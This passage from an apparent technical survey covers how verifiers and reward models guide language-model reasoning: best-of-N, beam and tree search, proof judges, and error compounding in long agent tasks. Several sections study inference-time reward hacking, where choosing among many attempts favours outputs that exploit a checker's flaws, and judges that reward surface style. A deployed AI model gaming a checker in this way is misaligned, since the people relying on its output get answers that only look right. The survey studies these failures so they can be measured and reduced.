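One likely reason is that the policies had become better judges than the PRM. Both beat it on ProcessBench, the error-finding test described earlier. A checker can help weaker policies more. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a reward model on worked examples and used it to choose among 16 attempts by models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained for reasoning. Accuracy rose by as much as 17.4 points over a single attempt, though plain majority voting would have provided some of that gain.

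Tests of newer PRMs have not settled the matter, because most of those in 2026 used small policies. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM choosing among eight attempts beat majority voting on average on logic problems, with both an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a Qwen policy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests a new PRM on MATH500, the same 500 problems OpenAI had used three years earlier. With six policies and up to 128 attempts, it finds that the new PRM did slightly better on average than the Qwen team's PRM.

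A PRM can also make the choice of answer worse outside the subject it was built for. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers questions that a model answers by looking up documents. With 128 attempts at each of 500 questions from three datasets, both the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and the broader VersaPRM chose worse answers as the number of attempts grew, and often did worse than majority voting. A step in this setting can be logical and still misreport the document, and neither PRM had learned to check for that.

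### Systems that write and check proofs

The best recent results come from general reasoning models that read a whole solution and write out a judgment. Most of these models give one verdict per solution instead of scoring each step, although they have to examine the steps to reach that verdict.

Mahdavi and colleagues combined two ways of using such a judge. In a knockout tournament, the model compares two solutions at a time and the better one advances, which takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* solutions. In direct judging, the model assesses each solution separately many times and averages the verdicts. Direct judging is more reliable but takes more computation, so they used the tournament to narrow the field and direct judging to pick the winner. In their largest test, the tournament reduced 256 proofs to 16, and the model then judged each of those 32 times. This took about 752 model calls,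 not counting those used to write the proofs.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, both wrote and judged the solutions. On problems with a final answer, the combined method clearly beat majority voting, and on AIME 2025 it got every problem right in all eight runs. Self-judging did much better here than Feng and colleagues found, though with a different policy and far more judging. There is less evidence for proofs. On one olympiad problem at the edge of the model's ability, the method chose a correct proof half the time, while the tournament alone never did.

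Judging each step separately lowered overall accuracy when Mahdavi and colleagues tried it. They had a model split proofs into steps, judge each one, and accept a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often right, but the judge rejected too many sound ones. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a flawless 30-step proof has only a 55% chance of passing.

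They also found signs that judges respond to style. A rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", and right if the proof contained a row of three hyphens, agreed with human graders 65% of the time on one test set, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's stronger models often separated sections with hyphens. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge with reinforcement learning, it got better at grading proofs but no better at approving only solutions with the right final answer. They suspected that it had mostly learned to spot poor presentation, such as missing justifications.

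*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If it accepted none, the models used the judges' criticisms to revise the most promising proofs, for up to eight rounds. A separate panel then made the final choice. The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold.

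Moshkov and colleagues tested several rules on 300 proofs from practice problems to see how much the strict rule mattered. They treated a proof as right if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it full marks. By their figures, about 123 of the 300 were right, and the last column below is based on that count.

| Judges and votes needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were right |
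|---|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Version fine-tuned on proofs, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| Both specialised versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Both specialised versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |

The strict rule rejected four in five correct proofs. This was acceptable because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision and could still become the final choice, whereas accepting a wrong proof ended the search. Two judges with different weaknesses also did better than one. On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other specialised version vetoed six of them.

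One of the 25 accepted proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all three versions of the model had given it full marks eight times out of eight. At the olympiad itself, the system's own judges and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 points. The two extra points came from Problems 3 and 6, where official graders gave the proofs one point each. Since the outside jury missed the same errors as the system, the error rates in the table may be too low.

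These results do not isolate the effect of checking at deployment. NVIDIA had trained one of the three versions with a verifier's scores as the reward, much as DeepSeek trained *DeepSeekMath-V2*, and had fine-tuned another on proofs and judgments by a DeepSeek model. Moshkov and colleagues also did not report how the same models would have scored with the same computation but no judging. They found that simply writing more proofs has limited value. Doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total score on 30 practice problems from 135 to 139 out of 210. Using about the same computation for 64 attempts by a second version instead raised it to 159.

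### How more attempts can lower accuracy

Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts contain a flaw that makes the checker score them above every attempt without it. If the policy makes only one attempt, the chance of returning a flawed one is just 1%. With N attempts, best-of-N returns a flawed attempt whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 99% for N = 512.

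The flaw competes with the benefit of sampling more. Suppose that 20% of the policy's other attempts are right, and that the checker picks a right one whenever the pool has one and no flawed attempt. Then:

accuracy = 0.99^N × (1 − 0.8^N)

Accuracy rises from 20% with one attempt to a peak of 83% with 14, then falls to 53% with 64 and below 1% with 512. The checker works very well on 99% of attempts, but a large enough pool will nearly always contain one that it misjudges. The selection rule picks out these mistakes even though the policy is frozen. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking at inference time.

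Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed this in general. They rescale the checker's scores so that the policy's attempts spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attempt with a rescaled score *u* = 0.9 then beats 90% of what the policy writes. The highest of N such scores has the density N*u*^(N−1), which bunches up towards 1 as N grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, follows by integration:

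divergence = ∫₀¹ N*u*^(N−1) log(N*u*^(N−1)) d*u* = log N − (N − 1)/N

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N output and the policy's usual output, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0 for one attempt, 1.2 for 8, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Best-of-N therefore moves the output away from the policy's usual behaviour quite slowly, by about 0.7 per doubling once N is large. The formula does not depend on how good the checker is, so selection shifts the output just as far whether high scores go to better answers or to mistakes the checker overrates.

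Khalaf and colleagues also proved that, as N grows, the average true quality of the chosen attempt either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. So if accuracy has risen and then started to fall, generating more attempts will not raise it again.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy can fall as the number of attempts grows. They sampled up to 512 attempts from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and chose among them with a general reward model, not a PRM. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 attempts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

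PRMs seem less prone to this within the subject they were trained on. Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept improving up to 1,860 attempts, while their ORM lost a little accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems as N grew. But their PRM still missed some errors, and accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there were ten. The two PRMs in *PRO-Step* were used outside their subject and declined much as Yu and colleagues' reward model did.

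The evidence on choosing among actions comes from a simulated robot. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …*, had a robot policy propose up to 75 short sequences of movements and a simulator predict which would be safest and most useful. They then introduced errors into the simulator's predictions. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%. But safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between 30 candidates and 75 in a group of tasks that they singled out because this effect was strong.

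### Relying less on the highest score

The obvious remedy is to stop at a moderate N, but finding the right one requires a set of attempts whose true quality is known. Khalaf and colleagues give a procedure for calculating the turning point from such a set.

They also study soft best-of-N, which draws an attempt at random and favours high scores without always taking the highest. Attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, has the probability

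Pr(*i*) = exp(λ*r*ᵢ) / (exp(λ*r*₁) + … + exp(λ*r*_N))

With λ = 0, soft best-of-N is equally likely to return any attempt, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Suppose a pool of 64 attempts has one flawed attempt with a score of 1, twelve right ones with 0.9 and 51 wrong ones with 0.3. Ordinary best-of-N always returns the flawed one. With λ = 10, soft best-of-N returns it 18% of the time and a right one 81% of the time. But soft best-of-N also sometimes returns a lower-scored attempt when the top score is deserved.

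Khalaf and colleagues ran a test in which they made the reward model misleading for its top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more attempts, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. The gains were smaller in the robot experiment. At 75 candidates, the best settings raised safe completion by about four points for two kinds of simulator error and about one point for the third, and no single setting was best in every case.

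Pessimistic scoring instead lowers the score of any attempt that looks unlike the ones the policy usually writes, on the theory that the checker is least reliable there. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a warning:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

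They trained the network only on GSM8K. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

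The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical attempt and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than any method that used the score (last column). Majority voting similarly favors what the policy usually does, which may be part of why it is so hard to beat.

Score-weighted voting also offers some protection when different attempts can reach the same answer. In the pool of 64 above, the flawed attempt adds a weight of 1 to its answer, while the twelve correct attempts together add 10.8 to theirs, so the flawed answer can win only if many other attempts share it.

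None of these rules helps when the checker confidently misses an error and nothing else about the attempt looks unusual. Khattar and colleagues tried a stricter rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe and then chose the most useful of the rest. On the same saved decisions, this rule chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

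## Checking steps while the solution is being written

Best-of-N scores a solution only after the policy has finished it, so the policy may continue for pages after an early mistake. A checker that scores steps as they appear can stop such an attempt early, which in principle saves a lot of computation. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. Only 1 in 1,024 complete attempts is right, so best-of-N needs about a thousand attempts to have a decent chance of finding one. With a perfect checker, the policy can retry each step until it is right, which takes two tries per step on average, or about as much writing as two complete attempts.

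Real checkers make mistakes, and a mistake during the writing can cost more than one at the end.

### Beam search

Step-wise beam search is the standard method:

1. The policy proposes several opening steps.
2. The checker scores each partial solution.
3. The system keeps the best *b* of them (*b* is the beam width) and discards the rest.
4. The policy proposes *e* continuations of each survivor, which makes *b* × *e* new candidates.
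5. Stages 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, and the system then picks an answer by score or by vote.

With *b* = 1 this is greedy search. *LATTS* (2025) also describes lookahead search, in which the policy writes a few steps further before the checker scores a candidate. This gives the checker more of the solution to base its score on but uses more compute.

A small tree shows what can go wrong. Suppose the buses for the school trip have 60 seats, so 177 people need 3 buses. The policy proposes three opening steps, and the beam width is 2.

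| Branch | Opening step | Score | Best continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 24 + 9 = 177 people | 0.60 | 177 / 60 = 2.95, so 3 buses | 0.95, if anyone asked |
| B | 168 / 60 = 2.8, so the pupils need 3 buses | 0.90 | The teachers need another bus, so 4 buses | 0.50 |
| C | 7 × 24 + 9 = 187 people | 0.70 | 187 / 60 = 3.12, so 4 buses | 0.55 |

The checker underrates A and misses the false sum in C. The search therefore keeps B and C, the policy proposes two continuations of each, and all four end with the answer 4 buses. Best-of-N with the same checker and the same three solutions would have chosen A, whether it ranked them by the product of the step scores, the minimum or the last step's score. The checker's scores separated the complete solutions well, but beam search had already dropped A based on the scores for the first line.

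He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that beam search can lose the right solution even when the policy proposes the right continuation. In the case they constructed, the policy writes the right continuation with probability 1/*C* at each point, and beam search loses the right solution at least half the time if it samples *C*²/16 continuations or fewer. If the probability is 2%, that limit is 156 samples, which would include the right continuation 96% of the time. A rare continuation that is drawn even once looks more likely than it is, and such continuations crowd out the right one. Discarding continuations that turn up too seldom reduces the samples needed from roughly *C*² to roughly *C*, provided that the policy also gives the right solution the highest probability at every stage. The scores in this analysis are the policy's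 own probabilities rather than a checker's, but beam search can't recover a discarded solution with either.

### Tree search

Tree search keeps the branches it has not yet extended, so it can return to them. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. In the example above, it would extend B, then C, and then go back to A, because A's score of 0.60 is higher than any score it found under B or C.

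Monte Carlo tree search relies less on early scores. In each round it moves down the tree, favouring branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and adds a new step. The policy then finishes the solution, and the search adds the result to a running average at every step along the path. A branch's low early score can rise as the policy finishes more solutions from it, but generating those solutions takes more compute.

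### How small errors build up

Small error rates compound in a search, as they do when a judge checks a proof step by step. A checker that keeps the good branch 95% of the time at each step will lose it in most 20-step solutions.

The checker's errors can also accumulate even if none of them is serious. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a sampler that multiplies the policy's probability for each possible next step by the checker's score for the result, then picks a step with probability proportional to that product. If the scores are exact step values, the sampler produces the policy's own solutions with the wrong ones filtered out.

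In the paper's example, a policy writes a string of *H* letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The checker is exact except that it overrates any partial string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, an average of 52.4% of the sampler's letters are a's, when 50% should be. Over 100 letters this is hard to notice, because the expected number of a's is off by only half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters it is off by almost five standard deviations, and the output hardly resembles the correct distribution. In general, the distortion grows like ε√*H*.

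In a second example, the checker's score reflects the previous step instead of the current one, so it gives the sampler no guidance. A sampler that could undo its last choice would be able to use the score, though, because it contains information about whether that choice was good.

### A sampler that can delete steps

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, allows this. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each point the walk can add a step or delete the latest one, with these weights:

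- weight of adding step *a* = policy's probability of *a* × score of the partial solution with *a* added
- weight of deleting the latest step = score of the current partial solution

The walk stays where it is half the time, a technical device that makes it converge. The rest of the time, it moves with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Suppose the current partial solution scores 0.4 and the policy has two equally likely next steps. If they score 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1 for going forward and 0.4 for going back, so the walk goes back half the time. If the checker overrated the partial solution and both next steps score 0.1, the forward weights fall to 0.05 each and the walk goes back 80% of the time. The walk leaves an overrated branch because the later steps score lower than the partial solution that led to them.

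The same weights also keep errors in the intermediate scores from distorting the result. Let *P*(*y*) be the policy's probability of writing the partial solution *y*. The connection between *y* and the partial solution one step shorter has the weight *P*(*y*) × score(*y*) in both directions. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's connections. A finished solution has only one connection, so its share of the time is proportional to *P*(*y*) times its final score. The intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes.

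The main guarantee assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the final score is exactly right. For a solution of *H* steps, the walk then needs on the order of *H*² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The square is expected for a walk that goes back about as often as forward. With a checker that can be off by a factor of 2, the walk therefore needs up to 16 times as many moves as with an exact one. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution, so the system may have to rerun it about *H* times, which brings the total to *H*³. A modification reduces this to *H*², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind cannot do better. Sampling whole attempts until one is right can take exponentially many attempts, as in the ten-step example above.

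Both assumptions are demanding. A checker that gives 0.01 to a partial solution with a 50% chance of success is off by a factor of 50. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient method can succeed if scores are guaranteed only to be within a fixed distance of the truth, say 0.05. They also prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average, without an exact final score. Mathematics problems have no such score at deployment, and if one were available, there would be little need for a checker. The method behind the weaker result takes about *H*⁵ moves and guarantees only that typical good solutions remain reasonably likely, so the system still has to choose among several outputs.

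The experiments are small, and none of the tasks resembles a competition mathematics problem. On the three-letter task with a trained checker, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model completed strings of balanced brackets, no setting of step-wise best-of-N or rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better (an error of 70 against 92) but did no better on the types of object. In most cases, VGB needed more computation.

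Even with both assumptions met, VGB samples from all solutions with right outcomes, including those with a harmless false sum.

### Accepting a wrong step and rejecting a right one

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses checkers that judge validity. The verifier takes the problem and the steps so far and gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the latest step is correct, assuming that the earlier ones are. If it accepts a wrong step (a soundness error), the policy builds on the mistake. If it rejects a correct step (a completeness error), the system can usually ask for another.

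The difference in compute is large. For example, if a policy gets each step of a ten-step problem right only 20% of the time, about 1 in 10 million unaided attempts succeeds.

| Verifier | Proposals needed per solution | Solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects half of right steps, accepts no wrong ones | about 100 | 100% |
| Rejects no right steps, accepts 5% of wrong ones | about 42 | 16% |

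The strict verifier more than doubles the computation, while the lenient one leaves errors in most of the solutions. But asking the policy for another step helps only if it can find one the verifier will accept. If the verifier rejects every version of a necessary step, the system has to abstain. Balcan and colleagues therefore bound both how often the combined system produces wrong reasoning, which depends on soundness errors, and how often it abstains.

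They also study verifiers that learn under a fixed budget of soundness errors. With a budget of zero, a verifier must reject any step it is even slightly unsure of, and in some cases allowing one more soundness error prevents arbitrarily many completeness errors. Rejecting a step also changes what the policy writes next, so a verifier in use has to check reasoning that a fixed dataset does not contain. In one construction, a verifier that learned only from an expert's past interactions with the policy had a much higher soundness error rate than one corrected on the reasoning that its own decisions produced.

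The theory has two practical gaps. It assumes that some verifier in the class under study always agrees with the expert, which nobody can guarantee for general reasoning. This kind of verifier also doesn't check for progress, so it would accept an endless series of true statements that never reach an answer.

### Search in practice

The early evidence was discouraging. Uesato and colleagues normally had a reward model choose among 96 complete solutions to each grade-school problem. When they had it choose after every step instead, the final-answer error rose by 1–2 points. They mention this early experiment only in passing.

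*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows a closer comparison because it tests the same policy (Qwen3-1.7B) and the same checkers with both best-of-N and beam search on MATH500. A single attempt was right 65.8% of the time. The best-of-N column below averages results from five settings between 8 and 128 attempts, with a mean of about 50 attempts. The beam width was 4, so the last column involves 48 candidates at each step, which is roughly as much generated text as best-of-N.

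| Checker | Best-of-N | Beam, *e* = 4 | Beam, *e* = 8 | Beam, *e* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Model trained on final answers | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 7B PRM | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| The paper's new PRM | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Three of the four checkers did worse at guiding the search than at choosing among finished solutions. Beam search guided by the PRM trained on human labels did worse than a single attempt, although the same PRM raised accuracy by ten points in best-of-N. One likely reason is that guiding a search requires predicting which partial solutions will lead to a correct answer (their value), while human labels mostly record whether steps are valid. This PRM was also trained on only a fifth of PRM800K.

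The new PRM is the exception. It also did best on Gaokao, a set of questions from Chinese university entrance exams, where its score rose from 63.5% to 67.9% as *e* increased, while the Qwen PRM's stayed between 55.6% and 59.3%. But its best search result on MATH500 only matches the Qwen PRM's best-of-N result.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the broadest test, on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and its matching PRM. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9%, Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, majority voting 71.4% and best-first search only 46.0%. Best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically indistinguishable, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated considerably more text than best-of-8. At least one of eight attempts was right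 79.8% of the time, so there was room for a better method.

The researchers traced the problem to the PRM's early scores. Near the end of a solution, the correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5. Ten steps from the end it was about 0.37, and it was generally lower on problems unlike the PRM's training data. Beam search has to use the early scores, while best-of-N can rely on the later ones. The study covers only one policy and one PRM.

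Search can also waste compute by extending the same partial solution many times when the continuations are nearly identical. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) examined a beam search of width 20 on grade-school problems and found that most continuations of a given partial solution had a similarity score above 0.95.

### Policies that correct themselves

This method works poorly for outcome-trained reasoning models, because they often try an idea, find that it fails and change course. A policy solving an equation might guess *x* = 3, see that this gives an odd total where the problem needs an even one, and conclude that *x* must be even. A checker that rejects the wrong guess also stops the policy from using it to discover that *x* must be even.

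*The Weakest Link Tells It All* acknowledges that its central rule, that one wrong step invalidates everything after it, fails when later steps can correct earlier ones. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) measured how often three PRMs recognised a correct solution. For solutions without errors, the Qwen 7B PRM was right 98% of the time, Skywork's PRM 93% and Math-Shepherd's 79%. For solutions that contained an error and then corrected it, the figures fell to 88%, 59% and 27%.

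The new PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* handles recovery explicitly. For each step it estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability *g* that the reasoning is currently sound then becomes:

*g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁(1 − α) + (1 − *g*ₜ₋₁)β

Setting β to zero restores the old rule. This lowered average beam search accuracy on the two datasets from 72.2% to 68.9%, but lowered best-of-N accuracy by only 0.8 points. However, even this PRM must score an error before the policy has written any correction. If the error causes the branch to be dropped from the beam, the policy never writes the correction.

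*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), however, found that reasoning models recover poorly when their first step is wrong, so filtering first steps may help even if filtering later ones does harm. It also notes that checking these models' steps is difficult in practice because most open PRMs can read only about 4,000 tokens, while the models may write 32,000.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids both defining a step and penalising temporary errors. Its checker is a 1.5-billion-parameter value model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces labelled only by final result. The search compares blocks of 4,096 tokens, long enough for the policy to make a mistake and correct it within one. An error that the policy will probably fix hardly lowers the value.

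### The same computation spent elsewhere

Reports of success with search often compare it with a single attempt, which uses far less computation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey, suggest a rough count for fairer comparisons:

computation ≈ 2 × (policy's parameters × tokens it writes) + 2 × (checker's parameters × tokens it reads) + cost of any other verification

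By this count, a 7-billion-parameter PRM that reads everything a 7-billion-parameter policy writes doubles the computation. Best-of-8 then uses as much computation as 16 votes, so even the 1.3-point lead over eight votes in Cinquin and colleagues' test was not at equal computation. Counting computation this way can also favour search. According to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using PRM-guided search matched the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. The small model can write about ten times as much as the large one for the same computation, not counting the PRM's.

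Wang and colleagues compared guided search with majority voting on four mathematics competitions, giving both methods the same number of generations. Their policies were small models that imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. With the smallest policy and 256 generations, voting averaged 39.7% and search guided by their value model averaged 45.7%. Replacing the value model with the Qwen 7B PRM lowered the search average to 40.2%. Search gained 5.9 points over voting with a 7-billion-parameter policy but only 1.4 with a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored lower with search (59.6%) than with voting (67.0%).

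They estimate that scoring takes less than 1% of the compute used for generation, because the value model scores only the end of each block. The figure would be much higher under Wei and colleagues' way of counting, because the value model has to read the whole block to score its end, and it is as large as the smallest policy. Score-weighted voting is a fairer baseline because it uses the same value model. It averaged 43.2%, so guiding the search added 2.5 points. The margins of error on the two averages were 1.0 and 1.4.

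Longer reasoning can be a much better use of computation than either, at least for a model trained to use it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o does not reason at length. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt, which used fewer tokens than 16 attempts by GPT-4o, and voting raised R1's score to 86.7%. Because these are different models, the comparison mostly shows the value of outcome training, and a developer cannot get the same gain by telling a model that has already been trained to write more.

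Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long attempts at the same problems. On hard problems, R1's shorter attempts were right 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%. Qwen3-32B's shorter attempts were right 22% of the time and its longer ones 45%. They also found that widening the beam in beam search left accuracy flat or lowered it in all the model families they tested, with a sharp drop for R1 and QwQ-32B beyond a width of 2. Their beam search used the models' own probabilities, so this result is weak evidence about search with a good checker.

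Methods that use the same amount of computation can also differ in waiting time. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that a system can generate all the attempts for voting or best-of-N at once, while beam search has to wait for the checker's scores after each step.

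## Long tasks and actions that cannot be undone

A solution to a competition problem may take ten or twenty steps. A software agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands, often takes more than forty, and some agents take thousands. Because errors build up, an error rate that hardly matters in a short solution can ruin a long task. An agent's steps also change files, accounts and websites, so deleting the text of a step does not always undo it.

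### How errors compound

Suppose the policy gets each step wrong with probability *e*. The checker rejects a share *d* of the wrong steps (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (its false-alarm rate), and the policy replaces each rejected step until the checker accepts one. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is then

error left = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

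Suppose 1% of proposed steps are wrong (*e*), and the checker rejects 80% of wrong steps (*d*) and 5% of right ones (*f*). Out of 10,000 proposed steps, it accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones and 9,405 of the 9,900 right ones. So 20 of the 9,425 accepted steps are wrong, or 0.21%. If a task takes 200 steps and a single error ruins it, the chance of success is (1 − 20/9,425)²⁰⁰, or 65%, compared with 13% without a checker.

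| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error left per step | Success over 200 steps | Steps proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 1.00% | 13% | 200 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.63% | 28% | 211 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.21% | 65% | 212 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.29% | 56% | 288 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.07% | 87% | 288 |

As with the strict and lenient verifiers described earlier, the detection rate matters far more than the false alarm rate. A detection rate of 40% is not unusually low, since even the best PRMs missed about half of the errors in science and logic problems. If *d* equals *f*, the checker doesn't help, because it removes the same proportion of right and wrong steps.

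### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that any accepted error makes the whole task fail, that each retry is independent of the last, and that the system can withdraw a rejected step without consequence.

Agents can recover from many errors. A coding agent that edits the wrong function may see a test fail and reverse the edit. The formula overstates both the damage from such errors and the benefit of checking for them.

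Retries are rarely independent, because a policy's errors cluster on the steps it finds hard. Suppose it gets 4 of the 200 steps wrong half the time and never fails on the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but the same checker, which catches 80% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones, now raises success from 6% to 47%, not to the 65% reached when every step has a 1% error rate. If the policy always gets a certain step wrong, retrying only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong version. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, measured this kind of dependence on grade-school mathematics problems. Success on one continuation of a partial solution had a correlation of about 0.49 with success on another. At that correlation, even a large number of continuations estimates the success rate only about as well as two independent ones would.

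The policy and the checker can also make the same errors, particularly if they are the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose a developer adds a second checker with the same error rates and accepts a step only if both checkers approve it. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, success over 200 steps rises from 65% to 91%. If they miss the same fifth of the errors, success stays at about 64%, and the second checker adds only false alarms. NVIDIA's olympiad system had this problem when three versions of its model all gave full marks to the same invalid proof.

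### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that error correction can keep a very long task free of errors when the task suits it. Their task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

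The system gives each move to a separate model call and takes a vote. It keeps sampling answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A lead of four gives a 99% chance and needs only about four samples per move. The system also discards responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a badly formatted answer is more likely to contain a wrong move. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small, non-reasoning models.

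Voting replaces the step checker here, and it works because the puzzle is unusually easy to divide. The division into moves is known in advance. A few lines describe the whole position, so a call does not need the previous half-million moves. Each position on the shortest route has one right next move, and right answers match exactly, so votes are easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues take the division as given and treat finding good divisions as a separate problem. In a software project, nobody knows the list of steps beforehand, an edit may depend on dozens of files, and two good edits rarely have the same text.

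Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If the policy gives the right answer to a step only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, requiring a four-vote lead lowers its accuracy on that step to 16%.

### Software and terminal agents

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to check a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real software issues. The methods were choosing among three finished runs, choosing among three proposed actions at every step, and checking only some steps. For the last method, the researchers trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to score the agent's first proposed action. The agent proposes alternatives only if the score falls below a threshold. The training data came from GPT-5.6, which graded alternative actions based on what happened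 when the researchers ran each one.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the cost relative to an unchecked run in brackets.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% (1.00) | 72.6% (1.00) |
| Policy picks one of three finished runs | 75.9% (3.50) | 74.3% (4.19) |
| Policy judges actions at every step | 75.3% (3.35) | 72.7% (3.99) |
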